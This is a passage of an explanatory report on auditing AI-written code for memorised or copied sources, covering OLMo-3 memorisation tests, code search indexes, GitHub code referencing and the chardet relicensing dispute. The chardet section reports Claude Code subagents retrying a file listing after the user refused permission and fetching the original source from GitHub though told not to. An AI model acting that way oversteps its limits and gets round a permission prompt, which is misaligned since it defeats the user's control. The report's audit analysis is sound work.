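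By the same kind of comparison, the models had memorised 0.3–1.0% of functions nearly word for word. The two tests mostly found different functions. For OLMo-3 32B, BLEU missed 92.2% of the functions that behaved like the original, and 66.9% of the functions with similar text did not behave alike. One of these fetches book ratings from Goodreads. The target's version has a BLEU score of 0.88 but replaces the original's secret key with the name of a variable. It matched the original on no inputs, so an audit that only ran the code would miss this obvious copy.

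The figures for C suggest that some of the 3.4% is ordinary variation between checkpoints. The target's code behaved like the original for 8.1% of the functions, and the reference's code did for 6.3%, a difference of 1.8 percentage points. If at least 3.4% matched only for the target, at least about 1.6% must have matched only for the reference. The later training can't explain those matches, because the reference never received it. Meeus and colleagues don't subtract these reverse cases, and an auditor using their method should also report them.

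A small difference in behaviour can also decide the result. A function counts as memorised if the target scores 0.8 and the reference 0.7, even though a single input may account for the difference.

### Many versions of the same logic

Functions that the target reproduced in different text tended to have many semantic duplicates in the training data. Meeus and colleagues defined semantic duplicates as functions with similar embeddings but different text. The table shows the average number of duplicates for Python functions and OLMo-3 32B.

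| Result for the function | Textual duplicates | Semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Similar text | 4.76 | 54.66 |
| Similar behaviour, different text | 0.89 | 83.17 |
| Neither | 0.22 | 13.78 |

In all five languages, textual duplicates better predicted similar text, while semantic duplicates better predicted code that behaved similarly but was written differently. Meeus and colleagues suggest that training on the same logic in many forms leads a model to learn the logic itself, and they recommend removing semantic duplicates before training.

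Their explanation is plausible, but this analysis doesn't use the reference model. A function with 83 close relatives is probably also a common one, which a good model could write without having seen that particular version. The target model may also have copied one of the relatives word for word. BLEU compares its output only with the sampled function, and the study reports no comparison with the relatives. Some of the "different" code may therefore be copied verbatim from another file, which a search of the whole training set could find.

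Meeus and colleagues also trained OLMo-3 32B to stop reproducing 275 Python functions it had memorised. Functional similarity tended to fall faster than BLEU, because changing one branch is enough to change a function's outputs. A developer could therefore lower the measured rate of reproduction while most of the logic remained in the model.

### Cheaper ways to compare behaviour

Running an agent for every pair of functions is slow, so Meeus and colleagues checked whether faster measures could replace it. They used 4,510 Python functions, 89 of which had target versions that behaved like the original in the agent's tests. The next table shows how many of these matches each measure found with its threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of the other functions.

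| Measure | Matches found |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 29% |
| CodeBLEU, which also compares syntax trees and data flow | 34% |
| Best of four embedding models | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge, three prompts | 45–60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, three prompts | 37–68% |

Language models were the best substitutes, but Sonnet's result was 37% with one prompt and 68% with another. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 89 matches (95% confidence interval 58–78%).

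At a false positive rate of 1%, the best judge would find about 61 of the 89 matches and wrongly flag about 44 of the other 4,421 functions. Only 58% of its reports would be correct, because real matches are rare. With a stricter threshold, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would find about 44 matches and raise about four false alarms. An auditor could use the looser threshold to choose candidates and then have an agent run them.

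The measures that need less compute may do worse in other languages. At the 1% rate, Llama with its best prompt found 60% of the matches in this dataset, but only 26% in Rust and 41% in Go.

Structural measures can miss a small error that changes a program's output. In one Rust example, the target and reference models both wrote code that computes a hash and checks whether it starts with five zeros. CodeBLEU gave both versions 0.61, but the target's version matched the original on every input, while the reference's matched on none because it returned the wrong values. A judge using the researchers' own prompt gave the target's version 1.0 and the reference's 0.2.

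A judge can still reach the right verdict for a poor reason. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) notes that in many benchmarks, models can guess the answer from similar words or small structural changes. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) therefore asks models for a proof that a program can check, and finds that models with similar accuracy on verdicts can differ substantially in the proofs they write. A checked proof would be much better evidence than a score between 0 and 1, but it would still concern only behaviour, so an auditor would also need a reference model to claim memorisation.

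### Earlier checkpoints as references

An ideal reference would be identical to the target except that it had not trained on the function. The OLMo-3 references lack the target's entire extra training stage, which used 100 billion tokens, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), the models' technical report. Those tokens included 10 billion from Stack-Edu, a collection of public code, and 10 billion from CraneCode, a set of rewritten Python. The extra training improved the target's programming ability. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the 32B target solved 51.2% and its reference solved 37.2%.

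The target model's greater programming skill could explain some of the supposed memorisation. One of the study's Go examples limits how often a user can make requests, using a standard method called a leaky bucket. The target wrote a working version, while the reference got the logic wrong. A more capable model might well have succeeded without ever seeing that function. This explanation is much less convincing for the Bulgarian commission rates, because programming skill wouldn't help a model guess them.

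The references can also hide memorisation. OLMo-3's earlier training included Stack-Edu, so the reference may have memorised some of the same functions. The third condition excludes any function that both models reproduce, even if both learned it from the same file. The measured rate could therefore be too high or too low.

CraneCode contains public Python files rewritten to improve their style and efficiency. When a model reproduces a CraneCode function, clone detection matches it to the rewritten version, so an auditor who wants to find the original author also has to trace that version back to its source.

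### What the rates apply to

The rates of 0.3–3.4% apply to an unusual selection of code, the 7–10% of examined functions that passed the filter. Functions with private business rules may be harder to guess than ordinary code, but they may also have fewer duplicates, so the rate for all functions could be higher or lower.

The filter also let through some homework exercises and programming puzzles, despite instructions to exclude them. One selected function issues speeding tickets with an extra allowance on the driver's birthday, which is a popular exercise for beginners. The Rust function with the five zeros solves a puzzle from Advent of Code, an annual programming event that the instructions mention by name. Thousands of people have published solutions to such exercises, so reproducing one does not reveal a trade secret.

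Like the extraction studies of copied text, this experiment gave models the real beginning of a training example, so its rates don't show how often users receive memorised logic. The tested models also hadn't gone through the later training that turns a model into an assistant or agent, though that training may not remove much of what a model has memorised. Pappu and colleagues found that, in a small code completion model, most examples memorised during fine-tuning stayed memorised after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers people prefer.

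### Closed models

Outsiders can't repeat this experiment on a closed model because they don't have its training data or earlier checkpoints. They can still measure textual overlap with a suspected source. *E2E-SWE* (2026) gave agents specifications of 186 public projects to build from scratch, then calculated the share of 12-token sequences in each agent's code that also occur in the original. The share exceeded 50% on 30 tasks for Claude Fable 5 and on two for Claude Sonnet 5.

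Sonnet 5, a rough control, had the same specifications, so the tasks alone probably don't force so much overlap. But the two models differ in ability and style as well as in what they have memorized, and matching 12-token runs would miss any logic that an agent had written in different code.

An auditor could instead use a model whose training ended before the suspected source was published. It can't have memorised that source, but it will usually be older and weaker, so the difference in ability may be even larger than between two checkpoints. The most useful evidence is then likely to be details that the task doesn't explain, such as unusual constants or a particular table of rates.

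## Searching billions of files for the source

The comparisons so far all began with a suspected source. An auditor reviewing an agent's code usually has none and must search everything the model might have trained on or the agent might have read. In March, Software Heritage (2026) counted 28 billion files in its public archive of source code. At a millisecond per comparison, a detector would need nearly 11 months to compare one function with all of them. Search tools avoid this by building an index in advance, so that each search examines only a small part of the collection.

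A larger collection also produces more false alarms. A detector that wrongly matches one unrelated file in a million would report 28,000 false matches from an archive of this size. Gabel and Su found few accidental matches of 77 tokens among 6,000 projects, but there may be many more among hundreds of millions. A similarity threshold that works for comparing two files can therefore be much too low for searching an archive.

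### Indexes of fingerprints

An inverted index works like the index of a book, listing the files that contain each fingerprint hash. The search tool computes the new code's fingerprints by winnowing, looks them up and compares the code only with the listed files. It starts with the rarest hashes, because they narrow the search most. The version that Gurioli and colleagues tested stops after 64 hashes.

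The lists get longer as the collection grows. If a billion files have 100 fingerprints each, spread evenly over the 65,536 values of a 16-bit hash, each list has about 1.5 million files. Gurioli and colleagues found that search time grew roughly as N^1.06, where N is the number of files, so a collection ten times as large takes about 11 times as long to search. Longer hashes would separate unrelated pieces of code, but they wouldn't shorten the lists for code that many files share.

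### Exact search with suffix arrays

A suffix array can find any exact run of text, however long. A suffix is the part of a text from some position to the end, and the array lists where each suffix starts, with the suffixes in alphabetical order. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the string `aabaca`.

| Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|
| 5 | `a` |
| 0 | `aabaca` |
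| 1 | `abaca` |
| 3 | `aca` |
| 2 | `baca` |
| 4 | `ca` |

Suffixes that begin the same way are next to each other, so a program can count how often `a` occurs by finding only the first and last suffixes that start with it. It finds them by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 41 steps for 1.4 trillion tokens. The infini-gram search engine counted runs of tokens in a collection of that size in under 20 milliseconds on average. Its index took up 10 terabytes, and one machine with 128 processor cores built it in about two days.

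Compression makes the index smaller but slower to search. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) stores one in every 32 entries of the suffix array and recalculates the others from a compressed copy of the text. The index is 0.44 times the size of the original text. Counting the occurrences of a string of up to ten characters took at most 0.4 seconds, but a string of 1,000 characters took up to 25 seconds.

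OLMoTrace uses infini-gram to compare a model's answer with its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the stretches with the least common combinations of tokens. The number kept is 5% of the answer's length, or 23 stretches for an answer of 458 tokens.
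3. Retrieve up to ten training documents for each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the prompt and the answer.

Finding the longest matching stretch from a given position takes one lookup. Suppose the answer continues with `abb` and the training data is `aabaca`. If the data's suffixes are sorted alphabetically, `abb` would fall between `abaca` and `aca`. The longest match is with one of these two neighbours, so the program compares both and finds `ab`. Finding the stretches in the OLMo 2 models' 4.6 trillion training tokens and retrieving the documents took an average of 4.5 seconds per answer.

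OLMoTrace is poorly suited to code because a match can't continue past a line break or a full stop. A copy of `sum_even` would be split into single lines, and a line such as `total += x` occurs in many files. Full stops would also split expressions such as `self.items.append(x)`. An auditor could search the same index without this rule, since suffix arrays don't require it.

Matches on common phrases can also lead to irrelevant documents. Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, asked the model for a short biography of himself and ran OLMoTrace on the result. OLMoTrace matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to a document about someone else. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the answer.

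Exact search also misses most renamed copies, because each changed name interrupts the match. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) allows words to be replaced, added or removed. It extends the query one word at a time and discards any variant that doesn't occur in the collection. It completed 95% of searches of 1.4 trillion tokens within 0.28 seconds. But it was built for ordinary language and accepts replacements with similar meanings, such as "bronze" for "gold", so it might not match `total` with `acc`. A random name would be even harder to match.

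### Nearest neighbours among embeddings

Embeddings can match code with renamed identifiers without requiring an exact run of text. The search tool stores a vector for each file and looks for the vectors closest to the new code's vector. To avoid checking every vector, it links each one to some of its neighbours in a graph with several layers. A search starts in the top layer, which has few vectors and long links, and keeps moving to whichever neighbour is closest to the query. When no neighbour is closer than the current vector, it drops to the next layer. Search time grows roughly with the logarithm of the collection's size, but the search can miss the closest vector.

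The vectors need a lot of storage. A vector of 1,024 numbers takes about 4 kilobytes at the usual four bytes per number, so vectors for 28 billion files would take about 115 terabytes, plus space for the graph. Each vector also has to represent a whole file, so a short function copied from a long file may be hard to find.

### HybridSourceTracker step by step

HybridSourceTracker, the search tool by Gurioli and colleagues, works in four steps:

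1. The SourceTracker model turns the new code into a vector.
2. A vector database returns the 100 snippets with the most similar vectors.
3. The tool computes fingerprints for the new code and the candidates, then ranks the candidates by Jaccard similarity.
4. The user gets a ranked list, which can include each candidate's author and licence if the collection records them.

The researchers took 10 million snippets at random from The Stack v2 and set aside 10% for testing. They cut fragments of 7 to 480 tokens from the test snippets and renamed words in half of the fragments, as they had in SourceTracker's training. They then checked whether the tool could find the snippet each fragment came from.

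The table shows the mean reciprocal rank for a search among 100,000 snippets. Each query scores 1 divided by the position of the true source in the list of results, or 0 if the source is missing, and the mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores. If the source is first for one query, fourth for another and missing for a third, the average is (1 + 0.25 + 0)/3, or about 42%.

| Fragment length in tokens | Average lines | SourceTracker alone | Winnowing alone | HybridSourceTracker | OLMoTrace |
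|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.5 | 5.5% | 20.4% | 10.5% | 26.1% |
| 15 | 2.2 | 21.9% | 46.0% | 35.0% | 31.4% |
| 30 | 3.7 | 53.8% | 68.3% | 68.9% | 39.2% |
| 60 | 6.5 | 81.2% | 84.2% | 89.6% | 44.3% |
| 120 | 11.4 | 90.5% | 91.3% | 95.4% | 53.4% |
| 240 | 19.4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 98.2% | 59.1% |
| 480 | 30.6 | 98.8% | 97.8% | 99.3% | 67.3% |

HybridSourceTracker did best on fragments of 30 tokens or more. It did worse than winnowing on shorter fragments because the embedding search often left the true source out of the 100 candidates, and re-ranking can't recover it. Fetching 200 candidates instead of 100 made almost no difference to the average score.

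Gurioli and colleagues attribute OLMoTrace's low scores to the renamed words, but the renaming was fairly mild. It applied only to words of at least four characters that appeared at least three times in a fragment, and each had a 20% chance of being changed. A fragment with three such words would have a 51% chance (0.8³) of staying unchanged. OLMoTrace's rule about line breaks may explain much of the gap, if the test kept that rule.

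Jaccard similarity is also a questionable way to rank sources much longer than the fragment. Suppose a fragment has 20 fingerprints and its source file has 400, including those 20. Their similarity is 20/400, or 5%. An unrelated snippet with 25 fingerprints that shares five with the fragment scores 5/40, or 12.5%, and ranks higher. Ranking by the share of the fragment's fingerprints found in each candidate would put the true source first. The test probably understates this problem because most of the snippets were short. A 480-token window contained the entire snippet 59% of the time.

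The results are encouraging for copied and lightly renamed code, but the test was much easier than a real audit. The Software Heritage archive is 280,000 times larger than the largest collection in the test, and it contains many more similar files that could rank above the source. Gurioli and colleagues estimate that the vector search would still take less than a second across billions of snippets, but the estimate doesn't cover accuracy. The test also left out Type 3 and Type 4 clones.

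Every fragment in the test had a true source in the collection, so the results don't show what happens when code is new. The tool would still return a ranked list. A useful control would be to search for code known to have no source in the collection and see how high the top similarity scores are.

Gurioli and colleagues also had a language model rate the wrong snippets that the tool returned, from 1 if the code was independent of the snippet to 5 if it was clearly derived from it. The average rating rose from 1.4 for the shortest fragments to 2.6 for the longest. They suggest that such snippets may have influenced the code's generation, but that can't be true in this test, because the fragments were copied from other snippets rather than generated by a model. The ratings show that a search can easily return a plausible source that isn't the real one.

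A more realistic test would start with code that a model wrote. *Testing for live approximate search of GenAI code* describes a test in which GPT-4.1 writes 100 programs in the style of popular JavaScript packages. A fingerprint search then compares the programs with the 50,000 packages that other packages depend on most, and a person reviews the matches. Because the prompts ask for imitation, matches would probably be more common than in everyday work.

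### Open archives

Software Heritage collects code from sites such as GitHub and GitLab and from package collections. It stores each distinct file once and links it to the directories, commits and projects that contain it (Zacchiroli, 2026). The compressed files take up about 2 petabytes, and there are about a trillion links.

Each file has a Software Heritage identifier calculated from its contents. An auditor can calculate the identifier of a new file and look it up without comparing any code. This finds only exact copies, since changing a single space gives a different identifier. For anything else, the auditor needs one of the similarity indexes described above. As part of CodeCommons, its project on code used to train models, Software Heritage plans to develop similarity tools for comparing model output with billions of files.

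The Stack v2 records these identifiers for every file, along with the repository, the commit dates and any licences that a scanner detected. An auditor who finds a match in it can therefore look up the file's recorded history. This works well for StarCoder2, which was trained on The Stack v2. For a closed model, a search of public archives can find similar code but can't show whether the model trained on it. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but Gurioli and colleagues point out that nobody can search a summary for a function.

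### Searching the web for closed models

If the training data is closed, an auditor can search the web instead. CodeGenLink, by Bifolco and colleagues, uses a language model with web search to find pages related to a piece of code. It extracts the code from each page and compares it with the code being audited, using a clone detector or a count of shared words. It keeps pages above a chosen similarity threshold, then looks for a licence.

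The tool finds few close matches. Bifolco and colleagues tried it on code generated for 201 Java and Python tasks from two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Links found | Links judged highly relevant | Snippets with such a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeSearchNet | 101 | 278 | 29 | 26 |
| CoderEval | 100 | 263 | 14 | 11 |

The CodeSearchNet tasks were also easier than average, because an earlier study had found a relevant link for each of them.

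The clone detector was good at removing irrelevant links. At a threshold of 0.5, 88% of the remaining CodeSearchNet links were relevant, and at 0.8 all of them were. However, it can only filter pages that the search returned. Bifolco and colleagues didn't measure recall because nobody knew the true sources. Most snippets had no close match, which could mean that the code was new or that the search missed its source.

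Asking the model where its code came from isn't a good substitute for searching. Bifolco, Cassieri and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?*, judged 66% of Bing Copilot's links relevant, but only 28% of those from Google's Gemini. When asked for sources, Gemini often gave answers like "The code snippet I provided is written by me". Both assistants looked for links after writing the code, so even a relevant link doesn't show what the model had learned from. Current assistants may find better links, but the same objection would apply.

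### Testing whether a model trained on a file

Once a search has found a candidate file, an auditor may want to know whether a closed model trained on it. Some tests try to infer this from the probabilities the model assigns to the file's tokens. The simplest test averages the logarithms of these probabilities and treats an unusually high result as a sign of training. Li and colleagues built the CodeSnitch benchmark to compare nine such methods. It has 9,600 functions in Python, Java and C++, half from known training collections and half from GitHub code written after the tested models were released.

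Most of the methods were only slightly better than guessing. The researchers report the AUC, the probability that a method scores a random function from the training data higher than a random function from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. On the Python functions, eight of the nine methods averaged 0.61 or less across the models. The ninth, ReCaLL, averaged 0.80. It compares a function's probability by itself with its probability after a dozen functions that the model hasn't seen.

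ReCaLL may be detecting the age of the code instead of whether the model trained on it. The dozen functions all came from recent code, so they probably made the other recent functions easier to predict, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. In a real audit, the files in question may be just as old as the training data, in which case ReCaLL would lose this advantage.

Even ReCaLL's measured accuracy would be too low for an audit. With its threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of the functions outside the training data, it detected 28% of the training functions. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 candidate files were in the training data, it would correctly report about 28 and wrongly report 45. For one StarCoder2 model, ReCaLL's AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.70 after the researchers renamed variables and changed a fifth of the lines in the training functions. The simple average's AUC fell from 0.61 to 0.47,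 slightly worse than guessing.

### GitHub's code referencing

GitHub searches for matches to public code while Copilot is writing. In June 2022, it introduced a filter that let developers block suggestions containing at least 150 characters of public code, not counting spaces and line breaks. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) said that blocking didn't suit every use, and announced plans to show developers the matching code instead. GitHub then released a test version of this feature, which listed the matching repositories and their licences (GitHub, 2023). When the feature became generally available, GitHub said it had billions of files to index and only 10 to 20 milliseconds for each search.

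Code referencing compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with an index of public repositories on GitHub. The `sum_even` function has only about 120 characters, including spaces, so the tool would probably miss a copy of it in otherwise new code. The index excludes private repositories and code hosted elsewhere, and GitHub updates it only every few months. In an editor, the tool checks inline suggestions only if the developer accepts them without changes. GitHub says matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions.

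On 18 February 2026, GitHub extended code referencing to Copilot coding agent, which works on tasks in the background (*Copilot coding agent supports code referencing*, 2026). If the agent writes code that matches a public repository, its session log highlights the code and links to the original.

The "Block" setting blocks matching suggestions in an editor, but GitHub says the coding agent doesn't support it. Matching code stays in the agent's work, and the log only highlights it. An organisation that chose "Block" to keep such code out of its projects therefore has to read the logs and remove the matches itself.

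The session log is still useful evidence, since it records a match close to the time the agent wrote the code. But the link shows only where similar code exists, not how the agent came to write it. An auditor should also search the finished code, because the agent or a person may have changed it after the check.

### Why the best match may not be the source

Popular code, like the code in Copilot's recitations, has many copies, so an exact match can't show which of them a model learned from. *Software Provenance Tracking at the Scale of Public Source Code* reports a "combinatorial explosion" of identical files across different commits in the Software Heritage archive. If several copies have the same similarity score, the order in which the search tool lists them may be arbitrary.

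The real source may also be missing from the index. It could be in a private repository, on a website the archive doesn't cover, or in a project deleted before the archive copied it. The search will then return the most similar file in the index, which may be a later copy or code someone wrote independently for the same task. Finding no match doesn't show that the code is original either.

Licence information can be wrong even when the match is right. Someone may copy a file from a copyleft project into a repository with a permissive licence and remove the original notice. GitHub gives a sample log in which one snippet matches two files, one under the copyleft licence GPL-3.0 and the other with no licence found. In CodeGenLink's evaluation, 17 of the 240 licences the tool found were wrong, often because it had picked up the web page's licence instead of the code's. Di Cosmo (2026), the founder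 of Software Heritage, says it is hard to tell who owns a source file and what others may do with it. An auditor should resolve such conflicts before deciding what the project must do about a match.

Dates can help, but the earliest archived copy isn't necessarily the original. Suppose Ana publishes a function on her website in 2015, and Ben copies it to GitHub in 2017. An archive saves Ben's repository in 2018 and Ana's site in 2021. The archive dates make Ben look like the author. Commit dates aren't conclusive either, because git lets anyone set them to any value.

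Dates are more useful for ruling out a candidate. If a file didn't exist until after the agent finished, the agent can't have copied it. If the file appeared after the model's training ended but before the agent's run, the model can't have memorised it, though the agent could have found it online. In both cases, an older copy could still be the source. An auditor should therefore report every matching copy with its dates and licences, and name one as the origin only if other evidence, such as the session record, points to it.

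## When an agent rewrites code it can read

When someone uses an agent to rewrite a known project, the auditor already has the suspected source and must decide whether the new code derives from it. Agents can get low similarity scores even in source-conditioned rewriting, where they can read the original. A low score therefore doesn't show that a rewrite is independent, though people who publish rewrites sometimes cite it as evidence.

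### The chardet dispute

Chardet is a Python library that guesses which character encoding a text uses. Mark Pilgrim ported it from Mozilla's code and released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a copyleft licence. Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012. The licence kept chardet out of Python's standard library. In a 2021 comment quoted in *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026), Blanchard said he had no way to change the licence.

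In early March 2026, Blanchard released version 7.0.0 under the permissive MIT licence. He described it as a ground-up rewrite, made in five days with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The new version kept the old package name and public functions.

Pilgrim objected within days. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026) quotes both sides. Pilgrim argued that the maintainers had no right to change the licence, and that calling the release a complete rewrite made no difference because they had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code". Blanchard agreed that he knew the old code well and that the people who knew it had not been kept separate from those writing the new version. But he called such separation "a means to an end, not the end itself", and argued that he could show the new code was independent by measuring its similarity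 to the old code. JPlag reported a maximum similarity of 1.29% between the new release and the previous one, while many earlier releases had scored 80–93%.

Outside opinion is divided. Willison leaned towards accepting the rewrite as legitimate but found both sides credible. He quotes Richard Fontana, a co-author of LGPL version 3, who saw no basis so far for requiring the LGPL because nobody had identified original expression that survived in the new code. Bradley Kuhn is leading an analysis of the case at the Software Freedom Conservancy. Posting as bkuhn, he advises commercial users to call their lawyers in the meantime.

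### Reading chardet's scores

In Blanchard's *chardet rewrite controversy*, he later gave JPlag scores for the library's whole history. The table shows three of the comparisons.

| Versions compared | Average similarity | Maximum similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |

The averages could easily mislead. According to Blanchard, version 6.0.0 kept the old detection code unchanged, yet its average similarity to 5.2.0 is only 3.30%. The averages seem to be twice the match divided by the combined length of both versions, so the roughly 250,000 extra lines of generated code in 6.0.0 would lower the figure. The mean of the two versions' coverages can't be less than half the maximum, so for the rewrite it would be at least 0.65%, not 0.04%.

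The maximum is more useful here because it gives the share of the much smaller version 7.0.0 that matches anything in 6.0.0. JPlag found three matches totalling 47 tokens. Two are ordinary import statements and command-line set-up, and the third pairs a list of language codes with some unrelated assignments. This is good evidence that 7.0.0 contains no long passages of lightly edited code from 6.0.0.

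Blanchard also ran Copydetect, which compares individual files by winnowing, and found 10% similarity between the old `universaldetector.py` and the new `detector.py`. Part of this comes from the public interface, which he kept on purpose. Both files also count null bytes to recognise certain encodings and contain a table of equivalent encoding names. Blanchard argues that anyone writing such a library would arrive at these independently.

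### What the agent had read

In his first reply to Pilgrim, Blanchard said he had started in an empty repository with no access to the old source tree. He later went through the session logs and found that Claude had read parts of the old code during the project.

On the first day, a subagent (a helper that Claude starts for part of a task) tried to list the files in Blanchard's local copy of chardet. When he refused permission, it tried again with a different command. Blanchard himself asked Claude to consult a few older files, almost entirely his own work, for data and ideas. Two days later, while Claude was working on compatibility with older versions, its subagents fetched `universaldetector.py` from GitHub and read all 567 lines, which Blanchard hadn't asked for.

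By then Blanchard had already committed the new detection engine, so the engine's design can't have come from this file. The table of encoding names may have, because his log lists a table of name replacements among the things the subagents took from the file. The table may contain only facts, as he argues, but an auditor should still record that the agent had seen it.

According to Blanchard, Claude never opened the files that contain the core detection code. But it knew a lot about them from training. When he asked it to describe chardet without looking anything up, it explained the old design in detail, although it got the class hierarchy wrong and invented names for some internal states. The logs can't show how much of this knowledge went into the new code.

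### Clean rooms and agents

A clean room separates the people who study a program from the people who write its replacement. Compaq used one in 1982 to clone the BIOS, the start-up software of IBM's personal computer. One team studied the BIOS and wrote a specification, and another built a new version from the specification alone. Moumoula and colleagues point out that this practice is valuable because the separation is documented, not because the two programs look different.

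A coding agent can read the original code and write its replacement in one session, so the operator has to enforce any separation between the two jobs. Instructions aren't enough, since Claude's subagents read old source code after Blanchard had told Claude not to. Blocking a local folder doesn't work if the agent can get the same file from GitHub. An operator could remove the source from the workspace, block web access and keep a log of the run.

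None of this removes what the model learned in training, which may include the original code. Blanchard calls his process an approximation of a clean room, because both he and Claude had already been exposed to the old code.

Closed programs raise similar questions. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes ArtCraft, a set of open-source replacements for seven Adobe programs that a developer reportedly built with Claude Opus 5.5. The project calls them clean-room reimplementations based on public specifications and observed behaviour, but Guadamuz notes that we don't yet know whether this is true. Adobe's source code isn't public, which makes direct copying harder, but agents can also work from decompiled programs. Comparing the replacements with Adobe's source could reveal copied text, but checking the clean-room claim would require a record of how the developer and the agent worked.

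### Sixty-nine rewrites of six projects

Moumoula and colleagues tested how low JPlag scores can go when an agent has full access to the original. They took six popular copyleft projects, each with fewer than 15,000 lines of Python, and had agents rewrite them in the same language. The agents ran in GitHub Copilot with five different models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen 3.7 Plus, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each rewrite followed the same procedure:

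1. An operator opened a fresh copy of the project and pasted in a fixed prompt. The agent then rewrote the files in place.
2. If the prompt asked for a new architecture, another prompt told the agent to delete files that the new version no longer needed.
3. In a new conversation, the agent ran a set of behavioural tests and repaired the rewrite until it passed or the session ended. It could still read the original, but it had instructions not to copy whole modules or call the old program.
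4. The researchers archived the result and compared it with the original.

The operator never edited the code, and sent only the fixed prompts and the word "Continue". No prompt mentioned avoiding a licence.

Each project had five or six behavioural tests. Each test ran the original and the rewrite on the same input, such as an image or a PDF, and checked whether the outputs were close enough. The tests executed only 20–58% of the lines in the originals, so a rewrite could pass even if much of the project no longer worked.

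In one part of the study, all five agents rewrote Deep-Live-Cam, a face-swapping program, using three different prompts. The median similarity was 64% when the prompt asked for new names in the same file layout, 51% when it also asked for a different programming style, and 22% when it asked for a ground-up redesign. All 15 rewrites eventually passed the tests. The median rewriting session took 18 minutes, followed by 15 minutes of repairs.

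The larger part used only the ground-up prompt. Three agents, running Claude, Gemini and Qwen, rewrote each of the six projects three times, for a total of 54 rewrites. The table shows their mean JPlag similarity to the originals.

| Project | Lowest | Median | Highest | Below 25% | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-Live-Cam (face swapping) | 1.8% | 9.1% | 29.4% | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
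| algo (private network set-up) | 2.2% | 6.8% | 48.2% | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| agenticSeek (local AI agent) | 5.7% | 14.0% | 28.3% | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| ChatTTS (speech generation) | 9.1% | 16.5% | 36.7% | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| PDFMathTranslate (paper translation) | 4.8% | 11.1% | 19.0% | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| heretic (removing models' refusals) | 5.5% | 26.0% | 80.4% | 4 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| All projects | 1.8% | 12.6% | 80.4% | 42 of 54 | 46 of 54 |

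Of the 42 rewrites below 25%, 34 also passed the tests. The researchers chose the 25% threshold themselves because nobody has established one for whole repositories. Of the 29 rewrites below 15%, 26 passed.

### The same prompt, different scores

Running the same agent on the same project with the same prompt often gave very different similarity scores. Claude's three rewrites of algo were 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7% similar to the original. In 7 of the 18 combinations of project and agent, the three runs fell on both sides of the 25% threshold.

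Moumoula and colleagues split the variance of the scores by source. Differences between repeated runs accounted for 61%, differences between projects for 14% and differences between agents for 0.1%. The other 25% came from particular agents doing better or worse on particular projects.

Repetition's 61% of the variance is what we would expect if the choice of project and agent made no difference. With 54 scores in 18 groups of three, 36 of the 53 degrees of freedom are within groups, so differences between identical runs would then account for about 68% of the variance on average. However, three runs per group are too few to rule out moderate effects. The standard deviation between identical runs is easier to interpret, and was 13.2 percentage points, slightly more than the median score.

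Part of the variation came from agents that didn't follow their instructions. Some left original files next to the new ones. Others restructured the code again during the repair stage, when they should have changed only how its parts connected. The repair stage moved 18 of the 54 rewrites across the 25% threshold, 11 of them downwards. One rewrite of heretic went from 11.2% to 80.4%. Even without heretic, repetition accounted for 52% of the variance.

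### What a low score is worth

These results suggest that a low score is only weak evidence of independence. About 78% of the ground-up rewrites scored below 25%. Even if every independently written program also scored below 25%, the assumption most favourable to a claim of independence, such a score would multiply the odds of independence by only 1/0.78, or roughly 1.3. An auditor who initially thought independence was 50% likely should therefore raise that estimate to 56% at most.

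A lower score could be stronger evidence that the code was written independently. Of the 54 rewrites, 22 scored no higher than 10.5%, the maximum for rewrites of different projects. By the same calculation, a score in that range multiplies the odds of independence by at most about 2.5, which would raise the auditor's estimate of its probability from 50% to 71%. The increase would be smaller if some independent programs score above 10.5%.

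Chardet's score is lower than that of any of the 54 rewrites, but typical scores may differ for a project like chardet, which consists mainly of its own algorithms, while most of the projects in the study rely heavily on machine-learning libraries. One of the researchers, who had read all six projects, also wrote a new version of each that JPlag scored at 0%. A score of 1.29% therefore can't resolve Pilgrim's objection, which is about exposure to the old code.

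A high similarity score is much better evidence than a low one, which doesn't show whether the code was copied or written independently. Unrelated rewrites never exceeded 10.5%, so once the auditor has removed shared libraries and generated files, copying is the most likely explanation for a similarity of 60% between two whole repositories.

A publisher who wants a low score can also run the agent several times and publish only the least similar rewrite. Three runs were enough to get a score below 25% in all 18 combinations of project and agent, and the lowest of the three was never above 17.2%. Lower scores take more attempts. Six of the 54 rewrites scored below 5%, so if each run has an 11% chance of scoring that low, the chance of getting at least one such rewrite is 30% in three runs and 69% in ten.

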